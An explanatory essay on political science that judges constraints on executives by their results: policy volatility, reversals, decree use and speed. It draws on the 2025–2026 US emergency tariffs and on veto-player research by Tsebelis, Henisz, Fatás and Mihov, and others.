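# Measuring Constraints on the Executive by Results: Policy Volatility, Reversals, Decrees and Speed

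## What veto points are and why one might judge them by results

Constraints on the executive are the limits that other people and institutions place on what a president, prime minister or cabinet can do. A legislature can vote a proposal down, a court can strike it down, a coalition partner can threaten to leave, and a ministry's own lawyers can refuse to approve a draft. Political scientists usually measure these limits by counting the bodies that can block a decision, and they treat a government that faces more of them as more constrained. Another approach infers how constrained a government is from how erratically its policies move, how long its decisions last, how often it rules by decree, and how quickly its announcements take effect.

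Both approaches use the terms *status quo* and *veto player*. The status quo is the policy that stays in force if nobody changes it. A veto player is a person or body who must agree before the status quo can change, a definition the political scientist George Tsebelis introduced in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995). The number of veto players varies between countries. Changing a law in Greece requires only parliament's agreement, as *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) points out. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president must all agree, unless two-thirds of each chamber overrides the president.

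A *veto point* is a stage at which someone can stop a decision, such as a legislative vote, a court ruling or an internal clearance. Immergut (1990), in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, asked why doctors could block national health insurance in some European countries but not in others. The paper described these stages as a sequence that a proposal must pass through one by one. A *decree* is a binding directive that the executive issues without a new law, which in the United States mainly means an executive order.

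### One tariff and the people who could stop it

For example, the US Constitution gives Congress the power to impose tariffs, which are taxes on imports. The status quo is the existing tariff, and ordinarily the House, the Senate and the president must all agree to change it. But Congress has also passed laws letting the president set tariffs in particular circumstances, and each of those laws replaces those votes with another hurdle. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 requires a finding that a foreign country's trade practices are unfair. Section 122 of the same act limits tariffs to 15% and 150 days, unless Congress extends them.

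On 1 February 2025 President Donald Trump declared national emergencies, largely over illicit drugs, and announced tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. No president had used the law for a tariff before. On 2 April he declared another emergency over the trade deficit and announced tariffs of at least 10% on almost every trading partner. Nobody outside the executive had to agree beforehand, so anyone who wanted to stop the tariffs had to act afterwards. The two obvious ways were a vote in Congress to end the emergencies and lawsuits by importers.

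The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) traces what happened after importers sued. Lower courts held that the 1977 law did not authorise such tariffs, but they paused their rulings during the appeals, so importers kept paying. The Supreme Court agreed with the lower courts on 20 February 2026, 384 days after the president first announced the tariffs. Within three days he proclaimed a new tariff under Section 122, although the government's lawyers had earlier told an appeals court that this law had no obvious application to trade deficits.

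The replacement ran out on 24 July. Wiseman (2026), in the Associated Press article *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down*, reported that Congress looked unlikely to extend it so close to the midterm elections, and that by mid-July the administration was rolling out Section 301 tariffs to take its place.

The Court's ruling cost the government a lot of money. Monthly revenue from import taxes fell from more than $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March and April 2026, and the Treasury had to refund what importers had paid. But a good part of the policy survived under other laws. *Effective constraint* means how often, and for how long, others in fact stop, change or delay what the executive wants. By that standard the Court was a real constraint, though a slow and partial one.

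### What a formal count misses

A *formal count* is a measure of constraint built from the number of institutions with blocking power on paper, sometimes adjusted for party control. One of the best known is the political constraints index of the management scholar Witold Henisz, which his *POLCON_2005 Codebook* (2015) presents as an estimate of how feasible policy change is in a given country and year. Another is the checks variable in the Database of Political Institutions, which covers the executive, legislative chambers and parties. *DPI2023 Database of Political Institutions* (Cruz, Keefer and colleagues, 2025) gives the rules for it. The Polity project's executive constraints score fits the definition less closely because it draws on behaviour as well as institutions. Its coders read the history of each country and place the executive on a seven-point scale, and the Polity IV Project's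 *Dataset Users’ Manual* lists repeated rule by decree among the signs of "unlimited authority". Polity's data stop at 2018, and its outside funder withdrew in early 2020, according to the Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project*.

Counting veto points lets a researcher compare nineteenth-century Bolivia and modern Belgium on the same scale. It also lets a researcher test whether constraint makes policy more stable, which is hard to do with a measure based on results because stability is already part of the measure. But a count can misstate effective constraint, as the tariff story shows.

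**A body may hold a power and not use it.** Under the National Emergencies Act, any member of Congress can force a vote on ending an emergency that a president has declared. In March 2025 the House majority added a provision to the rule for an unrelated spending bill under which, for the tariff emergencies, no more "calendar days" would pass that year. The act's timetable runs on calendar days, so House Democrats could no longer force the vote (Roll Call, 2025). The Senate passed a resolution against the Canadian tariffs, but it stalled because the House had suspended its own authority to take one up (The Washington Times, 2026). The block lasted nearly a year. On 10 February 2026 enough Republicans broke with their party to defeat an extension (Roll Call, 2026), and the same week the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs (Fortune, 2026).

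Henisz anticipated part of this. He wrote that "neither the Constitutional existence of veto power nor its prior exercise" implies a real veto threat today, so his index adjusts for *alignment*, meaning agreement between the executive and those able to block it. The adjustment is sensible. Immergut's Sweden had two parliamentary chambers, but the Social Democrats controlled both, so the government could expect its health bills to pass. French presidents can refuse to sign government ordinances, but this power made a difference only when the president faced an opposing parliamentary majority, as happened under François Mitterrand.

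Party control alone does not show whether a chamber will check the president, though. Republicans held the House both when it disabled its power over the tariffs and when it took that power back, with only a slightly smaller majority the second time. A score based on seats would have barely changed. The checks variable would do even worse, because in presidential systems it counts both chambers whichever party holds them, unless voters choose among closed party lists, which Americans do not.

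**An actor on nobody's list of veto players may still block a policy.** On 9 April 2025, a week after announcing the worldwide tariffs, the president suspended the higher "reciprocal" rates on dozens of countries for 90 days. Investors had been selling US government bonds heavily, and CBS News' *Why did Trump pause the tariffs?* quotes him conceding that the bond market was "getting a little queasy". The economist Jeremy Stein had little doubt that worries about that market caused the pause (Stein 2025). Bond investors are not veto players in the strict sense, since no law requires their agreement. They still got a large change out of the executive in seven days, while the Supreme Court took more than ten months to end the same tariffs.

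In an older case, the European Union's written rules allowed governments in the Council of Ministers to outvote one another on some questions, but an informal agreement, the Luxembourg compromise, made unanimity the norm. Until the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting, every government in practice had a veto that the rules did not give it.

Part of the trouble is that scholars have to decide whom to count as a veto player. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, lists identifying the relevant veto players among the basic problems of empirical studies. Tsebelis set aside courts, influential ministers and army officers because he wanted actors that exist in every democracy. The main version of Henisz's index leaves out courts, administrative agencies, the military and the church, partly for lack of data, so it does not count the court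 that ended the emergency tariffs. A second version adds the judiciary and sub-federal governments, according to the University of Bremen's *Political Constraints V*.

**Rules may stay the same while behaviour changes.** The text of the 1977 emergency law did not change between 2024 and 2025. For almost half a century presidents had not read it as a power to tax imports, and then one did. Chief Justice John Roberts found that long disuse "telling" as a matter of law. It also matters for measurement, because one of the strongest limits on presidents had been their own reading of the statute, which no index of institutions records.

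Peru is a starker example. In 1992 President Alberto Fujimori dissolved Congress and took extra-constitutional power. The checks variable depends on scores for electoral competition, and coders at the Database of Political Institutions left Peru's scores unchanged because Fujimori held elections for a replacement assembly and did not unilaterally extend his own term.

A count of veto points can stay the same even when the rules change. In September 2026 Congress voted for a Russia sanctions bill that widens the president's tariff power. In *Congress Voted to Expand Presidential Tariff Power*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, DeLuca (2026) argued that legislators are now responsible for any duties that follow. The United States still has the same chambers, courts and presidency, and an index that scores whole countries has no obvious way to record that one kind of decision has moved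 from one branch to another.

### Reading constraint from what happens

An *outcome-based measure* gauges constraints on the executive by what governments do rather than by their institutions. The table lists four such measures, with the intuition behind each and a reason to distrust it.

| Measure | Intuition | How it can point the other way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Policy volatility*: the typical size of policy changes that economic conditions do not explain | An executive whom nobody can stop can swing policy as it likes | Courts, investors or a new majority may be causing the swings |
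| *Reversals*: the undoing of a decision by its maker, a successor, a legislature or a court | Where many people must agree to any change, decisions last | Frequent reversals may mean that courts and legislatures are doing their job |
| *Decree use*: how often the executive issues binding directives without a new law | An executive that seldom needs a vote has little to fear from those who cast it | The executive may turn to decrees because the legislature keeps refusing its bills |
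| *Time to effect*: the days between the announcement of a decision and its taking effect | Every person who must agree adds delay | Nobody may object, or the government may simply have the staff and tools to work fast |

The tariffs of 2025 and 2026 would score high on volatility. Much of the movement in 2025 can fairly be read as a sign that the president faced few limits, since he changed the rates several times himself. But the drop in early 2026 happened because the Supreme Court ruled against him. His own revisions and the ruling both reversed earlier decisions, but only the ruling is plain evidence of a constraint, and the bond-market pause falls somewhere between them. Sorting reversals by who made them therefore helps a good deal, though it takes more work than counting them.

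Some constraints leave no trace in results. If an executive drops a plan because it expects Congress or a court to block it, which political scientists call anticipation, there is no decree to count and nothing to reverse. Judged by results, a tightly constrained government can therefore look like one that wanted to change little.

Artificial intelligence makes the choice between the two approaches matter more. To impose a Section 301 tariff, the executive needs officials to establish that a country's trade practices are unfair, and some of them could object, stall or resign. If the executive used AI systems to do enough of this work that it no longer needed the reluctant officials, that would be a *bypass*, meaning an action taken without the consent, review or cooperation that a veto point used to require. Congress, the courts and the Constitution would not change. Neither would Henisz's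 index or the checks variable, because they leave out administrative officials. Any early sign would have to appear in results, perhaps as a shorter gap between announcement and effect. But that gap would also shrink if AI only sped up paperwork that no official had wanted to stop.

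## Do more veto players mean less policy change?

Measuring constraints by their results assumes that constraints affect policy. The main argument for this assumption is Tsebelis's claim that policy can change less when more people must agree to the change and when their preferences are further apart. He tested this on European labour laws, and others have since tested it on much larger sets of reforms, with mixed results.

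### The policies everyone prefers

Suppose the law gives every worker 20 days of paid holiday a year. Each party in the government has an *ideal point*, the number of days it would like best, and prefers numbers closer to that point. A party whose ideal is 30 days will then support anything between 20 and 40. It would prefer 39 days to the present 20, because 39 is nine days from its ideal and 20 is ten days from it. In general, as Ganghof sets out, a party with ideal point *x* will support any policy between the status quo *q* and 2*x* − *q*.

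If several parties must agree, only policies in the overlap of their ranges can become law. Tsebelis calls this overlap the *winset* of the status quo. In the holiday example it shrinks as parties join the government:

| Ideal points of the veto players (days) | What the newest one accepts | Winset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 20 to 40 | 20 to 40 |
| 30, 24 | 20 to 28 | 20 to 28 |
| 30, 24, 22 | 20 to 24 | 20 to 24 |
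| 30, 24, 22, 18 | 16 to 20 | none |

The last party wants fewer days while the others want more, so no proposal pleases all four and the law stays as it is.

Adding a veto player does not always make policy harder to change. If a party that wants 26 days joined the two that want 30 and 24, it would accept anything from 20 to 32, which covers everything the other two could agree on. Its veto would therefore make no difference. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, calls such a party *absorbed* and gives this as a reason why simply counting veto players can mislead.

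The distance between the parties also matters. Two parties that want 26 and 28 days can agree on anything between 20 and 32. If they move apart to 24 and 30, the upper limit falls to 28, and at 22 and 32 it falls to 24. At 19 and 35, they can't agree on any change.

Researchers often do not know where the status quo lies. But if the parties prefer 24 and 30 days, any entitlement from 24 to 30 days is stuck, because every change would leave one of them worse off. This range widens as the parties move further apart. On a single line, its width depends only on the distance between the two most extreme veto players, which researchers usually measure when they test the theory.

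### Why few veto players only permit change

If the winset is 20 to 24 days, nobody can pass a 30-day law. If it is 20 to 40 days, a government can pass one but may not want to. A single party whose ideal was 21 days, for example, would add only one day.

Having many veto players who want very different policies is therefore enough to keep policy stable, but policy can also be stable without them. Governments with many such veto players should tend to change policy little, while governments with few should vary widely, some changing it a great deal and others hardly at all. Tsebelis later applied the same logic to constitutions in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, where he argued that an easily amended constitution is a necessary but not a sufficient condition for significant amendments.

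The size of a change also depends on who proposes it. With parties at 24 and 30 days, the first would propose 24 and get it, a change of four days. If the second drafted the bill, it could get almost 28, the most its partner would accept, which is a change of nearly eight days.

### Seventy-five labour laws

Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, examined laws and government decrees on working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries between 1981 and 1991. They came from an International Labour Organization database and an encyclopaedia of labour law, and 75 counted as significant. He expected governments to pass fewer significant laws when their parties stood further apart, and more when they lasted longer and when they differed more from their predecessors. The data supported all three predictions.

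Tsebelis found that countries with more veto players pass fewer significant laws but more minor ones, and more laws in total. A researcher who counted all laws equally would therefore conclude that more veto players mean more policy change.

The effect was also small. According to Ganghof, the most divided government passed about one labour law fewer than a single-party government. The relationship is no longer statistically significant when four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, are excluded. Three of the four had stayed in office for a very long time, which gave them more time to pass laws.

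Ganghof's deeper objection is to how Tsebelis measured what parties wanted. Tsebelis relied mainly on expert judgements that gave each party a fixed position on a general left–right scale. That position is at best a rough guide to a party's views on night shifts or overtime. Ganghof suspects that if the test had failed, scholars would have blamed the scale and kept the theory. If so, the test's success only weakly confirms the theory.

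### About 5,600 reforms

*Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) uses a much larger sample of about 5,600 reforms in 13 countries from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, or nearly 18 per country per year. Research assistants read more than 1,000 country reports, most from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a business research service, and recorded every concrete change in social, labour, economic or tax policy that a national government had made by law or decree. For example, a new five-day qualifying period for unemployment benefit counted as one reform, but a report that a government had begun to tackle unemployment did not count.

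The study took party positions from election manifestos and measured the distance between the leftmost and rightmost party in each cabinet. It used the average position of the governments of the previous four years as a stand-in for the status quo. The main analysis left out second chambers and presidents, because these can block laws only under certain conditions and it is hard to tell which reforms met those conditions.

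Across all governments, Angelova and colleagues found no sign that divided cabinets reform less. Demand for change mattered more. Governments introduced about 26% more reforms in years when the economy shrank. The predicted number of reforms also rose from about 18 a year for a government that matched its predecessors to 25 for the one furthest from them. Very high unemployment seemed to increase reforms too, but that estimate was less certain.

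The theory did hold for *minimal winning cabinets*, which would lose their majority if any one party left. Predicted reforms in these cabinets fell from about 21 a year for the most united to 14 for the most divided. This effect was about as large as that of the government's distance from existing policy.

The prediction might hold only for minimal winning coalitions because they need the votes of every governing party and no others. An oversized coalition includes a party whose votes it does not need, so the other governing parties can pass laws without it. A minority government needs votes from outside the cabinet, but Angelova and colleagues counted only the governing parties as veto players.

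Tsebelis had argued that both complications matter little, because a small party may be able to cause trouble by resigning even if its votes are superfluous, and a minority government in the political centre can usually choose its allies. Ganghof doubts the second claim, since an opposition party may lose voters by helping the government look effective. Suppose workers get 20 days of holiday, a minority government wants 23, and it needs the votes of a party that wants 30. On Tsebelis's assumptions, that party accepts 23 because it is better than 20. But if the party will give up at most 60% of the ten days between the status quo and its ideal, it rejects anything below 24. The government then has to offer 24 to pass a law, so the opposition party has changed policy from outside the cabinet.

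Tsebelis had already found the same pattern in his 75 laws, where the effect was statistically significant only for minimal winning cabinets. This makes it less likely that the explanation was devised after the fact to save the theory. Because the pattern appears in two data sets of very different size, the narrower version of the theory is reasonably credible. One remaining weakness is that Angelova and colleagues gave every reform the same weight, although the theory is about how far policy moves.

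In the American case, the choice of whom to count as a veto player looks more convenient for the theory. David Mayhew found that the United States passes about as many significant laws under divided government as under one-party control. Tsebelis replied that the minority party almost always has a say, because 41 senators can block a vote on most bills. He may well be right, but the theory is hard to test if its defenders can add another veto player whenever the results don't fit.

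### Reading the theory backwards

Inferring constraint from observed change is harder than predicting change from constraint, because the amount of change depends on what people want as well as on who can stop them. Angelova and colleagues make a similar point when they warn against concluding from their results that recession and party ideology matter more than veto players, since recession and ideology measure demand for reform while veto players measure an obstacle to it.

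When those who could block a change agree with it, policy moves as if they had no veto. Henisz (2000), in *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth*, quantified this by placing an executive, a legislature and the status quo at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way along a line, in each of the six possible orders. In two of these orders, the status quo lies in the middle and nothing can change, so he scored the constraint as 1. In the other four, the executive and the legislature want to move policy in the same direction and can agree on a range covering half the line, so he scored the constraint as 1/2. The average score is 2/3. An executive scores 0 if it faces no legislature or one that is completely aligned with it.

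A president's alignment with the government can end with an election, as it did in Mitterrand's France. When he refused to sign the right-wing majority's ordinances, it passed the measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. Rapid policy change under an aligned president is fair evidence that little is stopping the government for now, but a poor guide to what would happen after the next election.

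**Anticipation.** Germany's second chamber, the Bundesrat, represents the state governments, and the federal opposition has often held a majority there. Manow and Burkhart (2007), in *Legislative Self-Restraint Under Divided Government In Germany, 1976–2002*, studied every bill of the period and expected a government facing a strong opposition majority in the Bundesrat to hold back rather than fight. An earlier version, *Legislative Autolimitation under Divided Government* (Manow and Burkhart 2004), reported that self-restraint was the main effect. Their model also implies that when majorities are narrow, both sides take less moderate positions, so party conflict becomes intense.

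This is a problem for anyone who uses open conflict to measure constraint, because open fights should become less common as the opposition's hold on the veto gets firmer. A ranking based on failed bills could therefore show the most constrained governments as the least constrained.

The success rate of bills is just as ambiguous. Bräuninger and König (1999) report that about 75% of the proposals of Helmut Kohl's government passed even though different parties controlled the two chambers. One reason may be that more than 40% of all proposals passed without needing the agreement of both chambers. Bräuninger and König also asked whether earlier scholars had underestimated the advantage a government gains from drafting the bills. A government that toned down its bills in advance could also reach 75%. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence of what the government originally wanted.

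Courts can have the same hidden effect. As power in France passed between left and right, parliamentary majorities copied the Constitutional Council's exact wording into their laws so that the Council would not strike them down. A count of annulled laws would not have shown this influence.

Expecting tighter constraints can even make a government faster. *Temporal Strategies* covers 1,966 German government bills from 1998 to 2013. Governments sped up their bills when they feared losing the second chamber and slowed them down when they hoped to win it. This pattern held for bills over which the second chamber has equal power. A burst of lawmaking may therefore mean that a government expects to be more constrained soon.

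**Demand for change.** After Sweden's 1991 election, a four-party right-of-centre cabinet replaced a single-party Social Democratic one. If each governing party held a veto, reform should have become harder. Instead, Angelova and colleagues found that reforms peaked, which they attribute to the change of ideology and the new government's attempts to fight a recession. In Austria they found a slump in reforms in 1994 and 1995. Both years brought an election and the formation of a new government, which most likely explains the slump without anyone having blocked reform.

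A clearer case of large change under an intact veto comes from Australia. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, other rich countries followed. Australia's Labor government made reductions comparable to those of Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives in Britain, although it did not in principle favour tax cuts for the rich. Tsebelis took this as evidence of what a single-party government can do, but Ganghof points out that Australia had another veto player, the Senate, where minor parties and independents held the balance of power. He argues that the American reform changed people's beliefs about what high tax rates would do to the economy, so politicians who had disagreed now wanted much the same thing. This enlarged the winset without changing the Senate's power.

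Australia also shows the limits of inferring weak constraints from a large policy change. In the theory, such a change means that the veto players' preferences did not surround the status quo at that moment, but the same veto players might still stop the next proposal.

### Results as choices

Economists had the same difficulty when they tried to explain why some countries grow faster than others. Many treated a good rating in the International Country Risk Guide, which covers risks such as the government seizing property or breaking its contracts, as a sign of sound political institutions. Henisz objected that these ratings record how investors perceive outcomes. Even if investors respond to those perceptions, that does not show that political institutions produced the outcomes. He also noted that the ratings are subjective, covered only about fifteen years when he wrote, and are not closely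 tied to political institutions.

*Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004), by Edward Glaeser, Rafael La Porta and colleagues, argues that a dictator who chooses to leave private property alone can earn as good a rating as a government whose courts and legislature would stop it from taking any. The usual example is Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew, where property was secure largely because he wanted it to be. On this view, a good result doesn't show whether the ruler could have acted otherwise.

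This is a strong objection, and it applies to every outcome-based measure. A president who issues few decrees may be unable to issue more, or may not need to. Steady budgets could result from a cautious finance minister as easily as from legislative oversight.

In *Unbundling Institutions*, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who study property rights, accept part of this objection, conceding that ratings of expropriation risk are "also outcomes themselves". They prefer a score for constraint on the executive because, they argue, it corresponds to the procedural rules that limit the state. But the best-known score of this kind, Polity's, rests partly on how executives have behaved. Glaeser and colleagues objected to it as well, because it reflects recent political events more than lasting rules.

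Opponents reply that written rules are an unreliable guide to practice. The emergency tariffs showed this for a single policy, and research on coalitions shows it more generally. Counting every governing party as a veto player gives the wrong answer for oversized and minority cabinets, and leaving out courts can also give the wrong answer. Tsebelis argued that constitutional judges usually make little difference, because politicians choose judges who share their views. Ganghof found otherwise in German tax policy. Judges and parties both believed in taxing different kinds of income equally, but the parties kept compromising on that principle for revenue and votes, while the judges did not. The Constitutional Court became a crucial veto player on tax, which is hard to see from the rules for appointing its members.

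Both objections are valid, since a formal count of veto players can be wrong about who has power, and a measure of results can be wrong about why nothing changed. A better response is to compare a country with itself over time. Manow and Burkhart followed one country's laws as control of its second chamber changed, and Angelova and colleagues mainly compared each country with itself. These comparisons cannot remove differences in what successive governments wanted, but they avoid treating a dictator who is content with existing policy as equally constrained as a prime minister who is blocked from changing it.

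## Policy volatility: how erratically governments change course

Tracking a country over time requires a measure of how much its policy changes, apart from the changes that the economy forces on it. Fatás and Mihov (2003) built one for government spending in *The Case for Restricting Fiscal Policy Discretion*, though their aim was to find out whether governments destabilise their economies by changing spending too freely, not to measure constraint. They estimated how much of the change in each country's spending was unrelated to the state of its economy, and used the typical size of those changes as their measure of policy volatility.

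### Turning budgets into a score

Some public spending, such as unemployment benefit, rises automatically in a recession, and governments also deliberately spend more when the economy weakens. Fatás and Mihov excluded both kinds of change and studied what remained, such as a pay rise for teachers before an election or a new cabinet's defence plans. They used spending rather than the budget deficit because the deficit grows in every recession as tax receipts fall. Their figure covers what the state pays for goods, services and its own staff, but not benefits or investment.

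For each of 91 countries, they took at least 25 years of data between 1960 and 2000 and ran a regression, a statistical procedure that finds the rule that best predicts one quantity from others. For any one country the rule is:

Δ*G*ₜ = α + β Δ*Y*ₜ + γ Δ*G*ₜ₋₁ + δ *W*ₜ + εₜ

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Δ*G*ₜ | Growth in government spending in year *t*, after inflation |
| Δ*Y*ₜ | Growth in output (GDP) in the same year, after inflation |
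| Δ*G*ₜ₋₁ | Growth in government spending the year before |
| *W*ₜ | Controls: a time trend, inflation, and inflation squared |
| α | The spending growth the rule predicts when everything else is zero |
| β, γ, δ | How strongly spending responds to output growth, to its own past and to the controls |
| εₜ | The residual, which is the spending growth that the rule fails to predict |

The volatility score is the standard deviation of the residuals over all the years, or roughly the size of a typical surprise.

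A government that hires thousands of people raises output in the same year, so an estimate of β could include the effect of spending on output as well as the effect of output on spending. Fatás and Mihov therefore estimated β from the part of output growth that they could predict from oil prices and from earlier growth, inflation and spending.

To see how the score works, suppose a country's spending normally grows by 1% a year plus half of output growth, and ignore past spending and the controls. Five years might look like this:

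| Year | Output growth (%) | Predicted spending growth (%) | Actual spending growth (%) | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −3 |

In year 3 economic growth was zero, so the rule predicts a 1% rise in spending. Spending rose 3%, which leaves a residual of 2 points. The squared residuals for all the years sum to 16. Dividing by 4 (one less than the number of years) and taking the square root gives a score of 2.

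The cut in year 5 accounts for 9 of the 16, so a single abrupt decision can give a country a high score. To check whether such cases drove their results, Fatás and Mihov dropped every country where this spending had ever jumped by more than five percentage points of GDP in one year, and they still found the link with political constraints.

Portugal scored 3.9% and Spain 2.6%, which means that in a typical year their spending growth missed the rule's prediction by about that many percentage points. Fatás and Mihov estimated that if Portugal had lowered its score to Spain's, the swings in its output growth would have shrunk by about a quarter. But both countries were dictatorships until the mid-1970s, and Portugal had a revolution in 1974, so each score covers a dictatorship, a transition and a democracy. Dutt and Mitra (2008) found that moves between dictatorship and democracy themselves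 make fiscal and trade policy more volatile. Some of each score therefore probably comes from the transition and is weak evidence of how constrained either regime was.

### How closely the score follows constraint

Fatás and Mihov compared the scores with the version of Henisz's political constraints index that includes the courts. The index alone explains 54% of the variation between countries, which is a lot for one political variable. They used the logarithm of the score and found a coefficient of −1.87, so a country 0.1 higher on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, tends to have a score about 17% lower. The gap between Portugal's and Spain's scores is about what one would expect between two countries 0.2 apart on the index.

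Presidential systems also scored higher, perhaps because a president, unlike a prime minister, cannot lose office in a no-confidence vote. But adding presidentialism, the electoral system and the number of elections to the regression raised the share of variation it explains only from 54% to 55%.

Using the volatility score to measure constraint means predicting a country's place on the index from its volatility. Despite the 54% figure, the typical error of these predictions is only about a third smaller than the error from guessing the average for every country.

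The link is also weakest in poor countries, where written institutions are often a bad guide and a second measure would be most useful. With all four political variables in the regression, the coefficient on the index is −1.38 for the whole sample, −2.21 for rich countries and −0.63 for the 60 countries with incomes below $9,000 a head. Among those 60, an extra 0.1 on the index goes with a score that is only about 6% lower. The four variables explain about 18% of the variation in this group, compared with 43% among rich countries.

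This also casts doubt on the 54%. Most of the variation in the index lies between rich and poor countries, and the regression that produced the 54% does not control for income. Rich countries may have steadier budgets for other reasons, such as a broader tax base or easier borrowing.

Other researchers have found the same link in other data. Henisz (2004), in *Political Institutions and Policy Volatility*, tested the idea that checks and balances steady policy, which many studies had assumed but few had checked. He examined nine types of fiscal policy, in calm periods and in upheavals, and found that checks reduce the volatility of revenue as well as spending. Dutt and Mobarak (2016), in *Democracy and policy stability*, found that fiscal and trade policy are steadier in democracies. They argue that when nobody knows which policy is best, spreading authority among more people makes the choice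 more stable.

The World Bank paper *Fiscal Policy Volatility and Growth in Emerging Markets and Developing Economies* (Arroyo Marioli, Fatás and Vasishtha, 2023) calculates volatility scores for 184 countries from 1990 to 2021. For all spending except interest payments, advanced economies that do not rely on commodity exports score about 4%. Emerging and developing economies score about five percentage points more, and commodity exporters another three, so a developing country that depends on oil or copper exports scores about 12%.

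Political constraints and control of corruption together explain nearly 40% of the variation in these scores, and both are statistically significant. But when Arroyo Marioli and colleagues add controls for income, dependence on natural resources and whether a country is a developing economy or a commodity exporter, the coefficient on constraints drops from −11.3 to −3.6 and loses statistical significance. For the type of spending that Fatás and Mihov used, the coefficient drops from −8.5 to −0.7. Control of corruption remains significant in both cases.

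Constraints may still matter, because oil money may weaken legislatures and courts as well as make budgets erratic. In that case, controlling for oil money removes part of the effect being studied. But a high volatility score for an oil exporter is still poor evidence that its ruler can do as he likes.

Arroyo Marioli and colleagues also found steadier spending in countries with more fiscal rules (standing limits on things like deficits or debt). Chile adopted several such rules, set up a sovereign wealth fund and gave outside experts a role in its economic forecasts. Its spending has become less volatile over the past two decades. Henisz's index would not capture these changes, because no new body gained a veto.

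Researchers disagree about some of the other causes. Arroyo Marioli and colleagues found less volatility in countries with floating exchange rates, but Agnello and Sousa's *The determinants of the volatility of fiscal policy discretion* (2014) found less in countries with more rigid ones. Their study of 113 countries also supports the view that politics matters, linking volatility to government crises, presidential systems and weaker democracy.

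Volatility may also be more than a symptom of weak institutions. Some economists had argued that bad policies go with slow growth only because both come from bad institutions. In *Policy Volatility, Institutions and Economic Growth*, Fatás and Mihov (2005) found that this was true of the levels of inflation and government spending, but that volatility slowed growth directly. The published version (Fatás and Mihov 2013) used data from 93 countries and estimated that one standard deviation more volatility reduces long-term growth by about 0.74 percentage points a year in one type of comparison and by more than a point in another. If they are right, institutions do not fully determine volatility, which makes it a less reliable measure of constraints on the executive.

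### The spread of economic results

The effects of constraints on the executive may be visible in the whole economy as well as in the budget. Besley and Mueller (2015), in *Volatility and Political Institutions*, modelled a leader whose discretion an institution can limit, and showed that the limit affects both the average result of policy and how much results vary. Besley and Mueller (2017), in *Institutions, Volatility and Investment*, used a version of this model to explain where Dutch companies invest.

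In the 2017 version, a leader makes either a good decision or a bad one. The decision stands unless the leader is constrained, in which case a legislature can veto it and impose a default policy whose result lies between the two. Suppose good and bad decisions are equally likely, and a good one produces 4% growth, a bad one −2% and the default 1%.

| What the legislature does | Possible growth rates | Average | Standard deviation |
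| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| There is none | 4% or −2% | 1% | 3 |
| Blocks only bad decisions | 4% or 1% | 2.5% | 1.5 |
| Blocks only good decisions | 1% or −2% | −0.5% | 1.5 |
| Blocks everything | 1% | 1% | 0 |

Every legislature in the table narrows the range of results, but average growth may rise, fall or stay the same. So if the model is right, a country's average growth is a poor measure of how constrained its leader is, and the variation in its growth is a better one.

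Growth data from 1970 to 2010 fit this well. Besley and Mueller counted constraints as strong only when a country had the top Polity score. Countries with strong constraints grew by 2.2% a year on average and the rest by 1.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the variance of growth was about 3.5 times as high under weak constraints, and output per person shrank in 32% of years, compared with 22% under strong constraints. The pattern was much the same among countries that had spent at least five years under each system, so it doesn't only reflect differences between rich and poor countries. Investors also seem to care, since Dutch investment in a country rose by about 90% after it adopted strong constraints.

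The model, though, treats vetoes as predictable, as if a legislature that blocks half of all good decisions weakened each of them by half. If the legislature blocks them at random, results can become more erratic. Suppose the leader decides well nine times out of ten, and the legislature blocks half of the good decisions and none of the bad ones. With the growth rates above, the standard deviation rises from 1.8 to about 2.0. A competent leader could therefore have a more volatile record when facing unpredictable opponents than when ruling alone.

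### When a leader dies in office

If a leader is tightly constrained, replacing that leader should change little. This is hard to test, since leaders often lose power because the economy is doing badly. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken 2005) therefore studies 57 leaders who died in office between 1945 and 2000 from natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths is unlikely to depend on the growth rate. It excludes assassinations, whose timing might.

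For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the years before and after and tested whether the gap was large for that country. Suppose a country's growth rate has a standard deviation of 4 points from year to year, and the comparison covers five years on each side. Chance alone would then typically produce a gap of about 2.5 points, so a gap of one point would be unremarkable, but a gap of six would be hard to attribute to chance. They squared the gaps before averaging them so that drops in growth counted as much as rises.

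They estimated that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changes growth by 1.5 percentage points a year. The effect came from autocracies and was strongest where the ruler faced no parties or legislature. In democracies, growth did not change noticeably when a leader died.

Later work has not settled whether autocrats affect growth more than democratic leaders do. *Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) used a test designed to be more reliable and also found significant leader effects, particularly outside democracies. But *Leader Value Added*, by William Easterly and Steven Pennings, estimated the contribution of every national leader since 1950 and found that few had a statistically significant effect on growth, and that autocrats were no more likely to have one. These findings may be compatible, because growth is much noisier in countries with weak constraints,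 which makes an individual ruler's effect harder to detect there even if it is larger.

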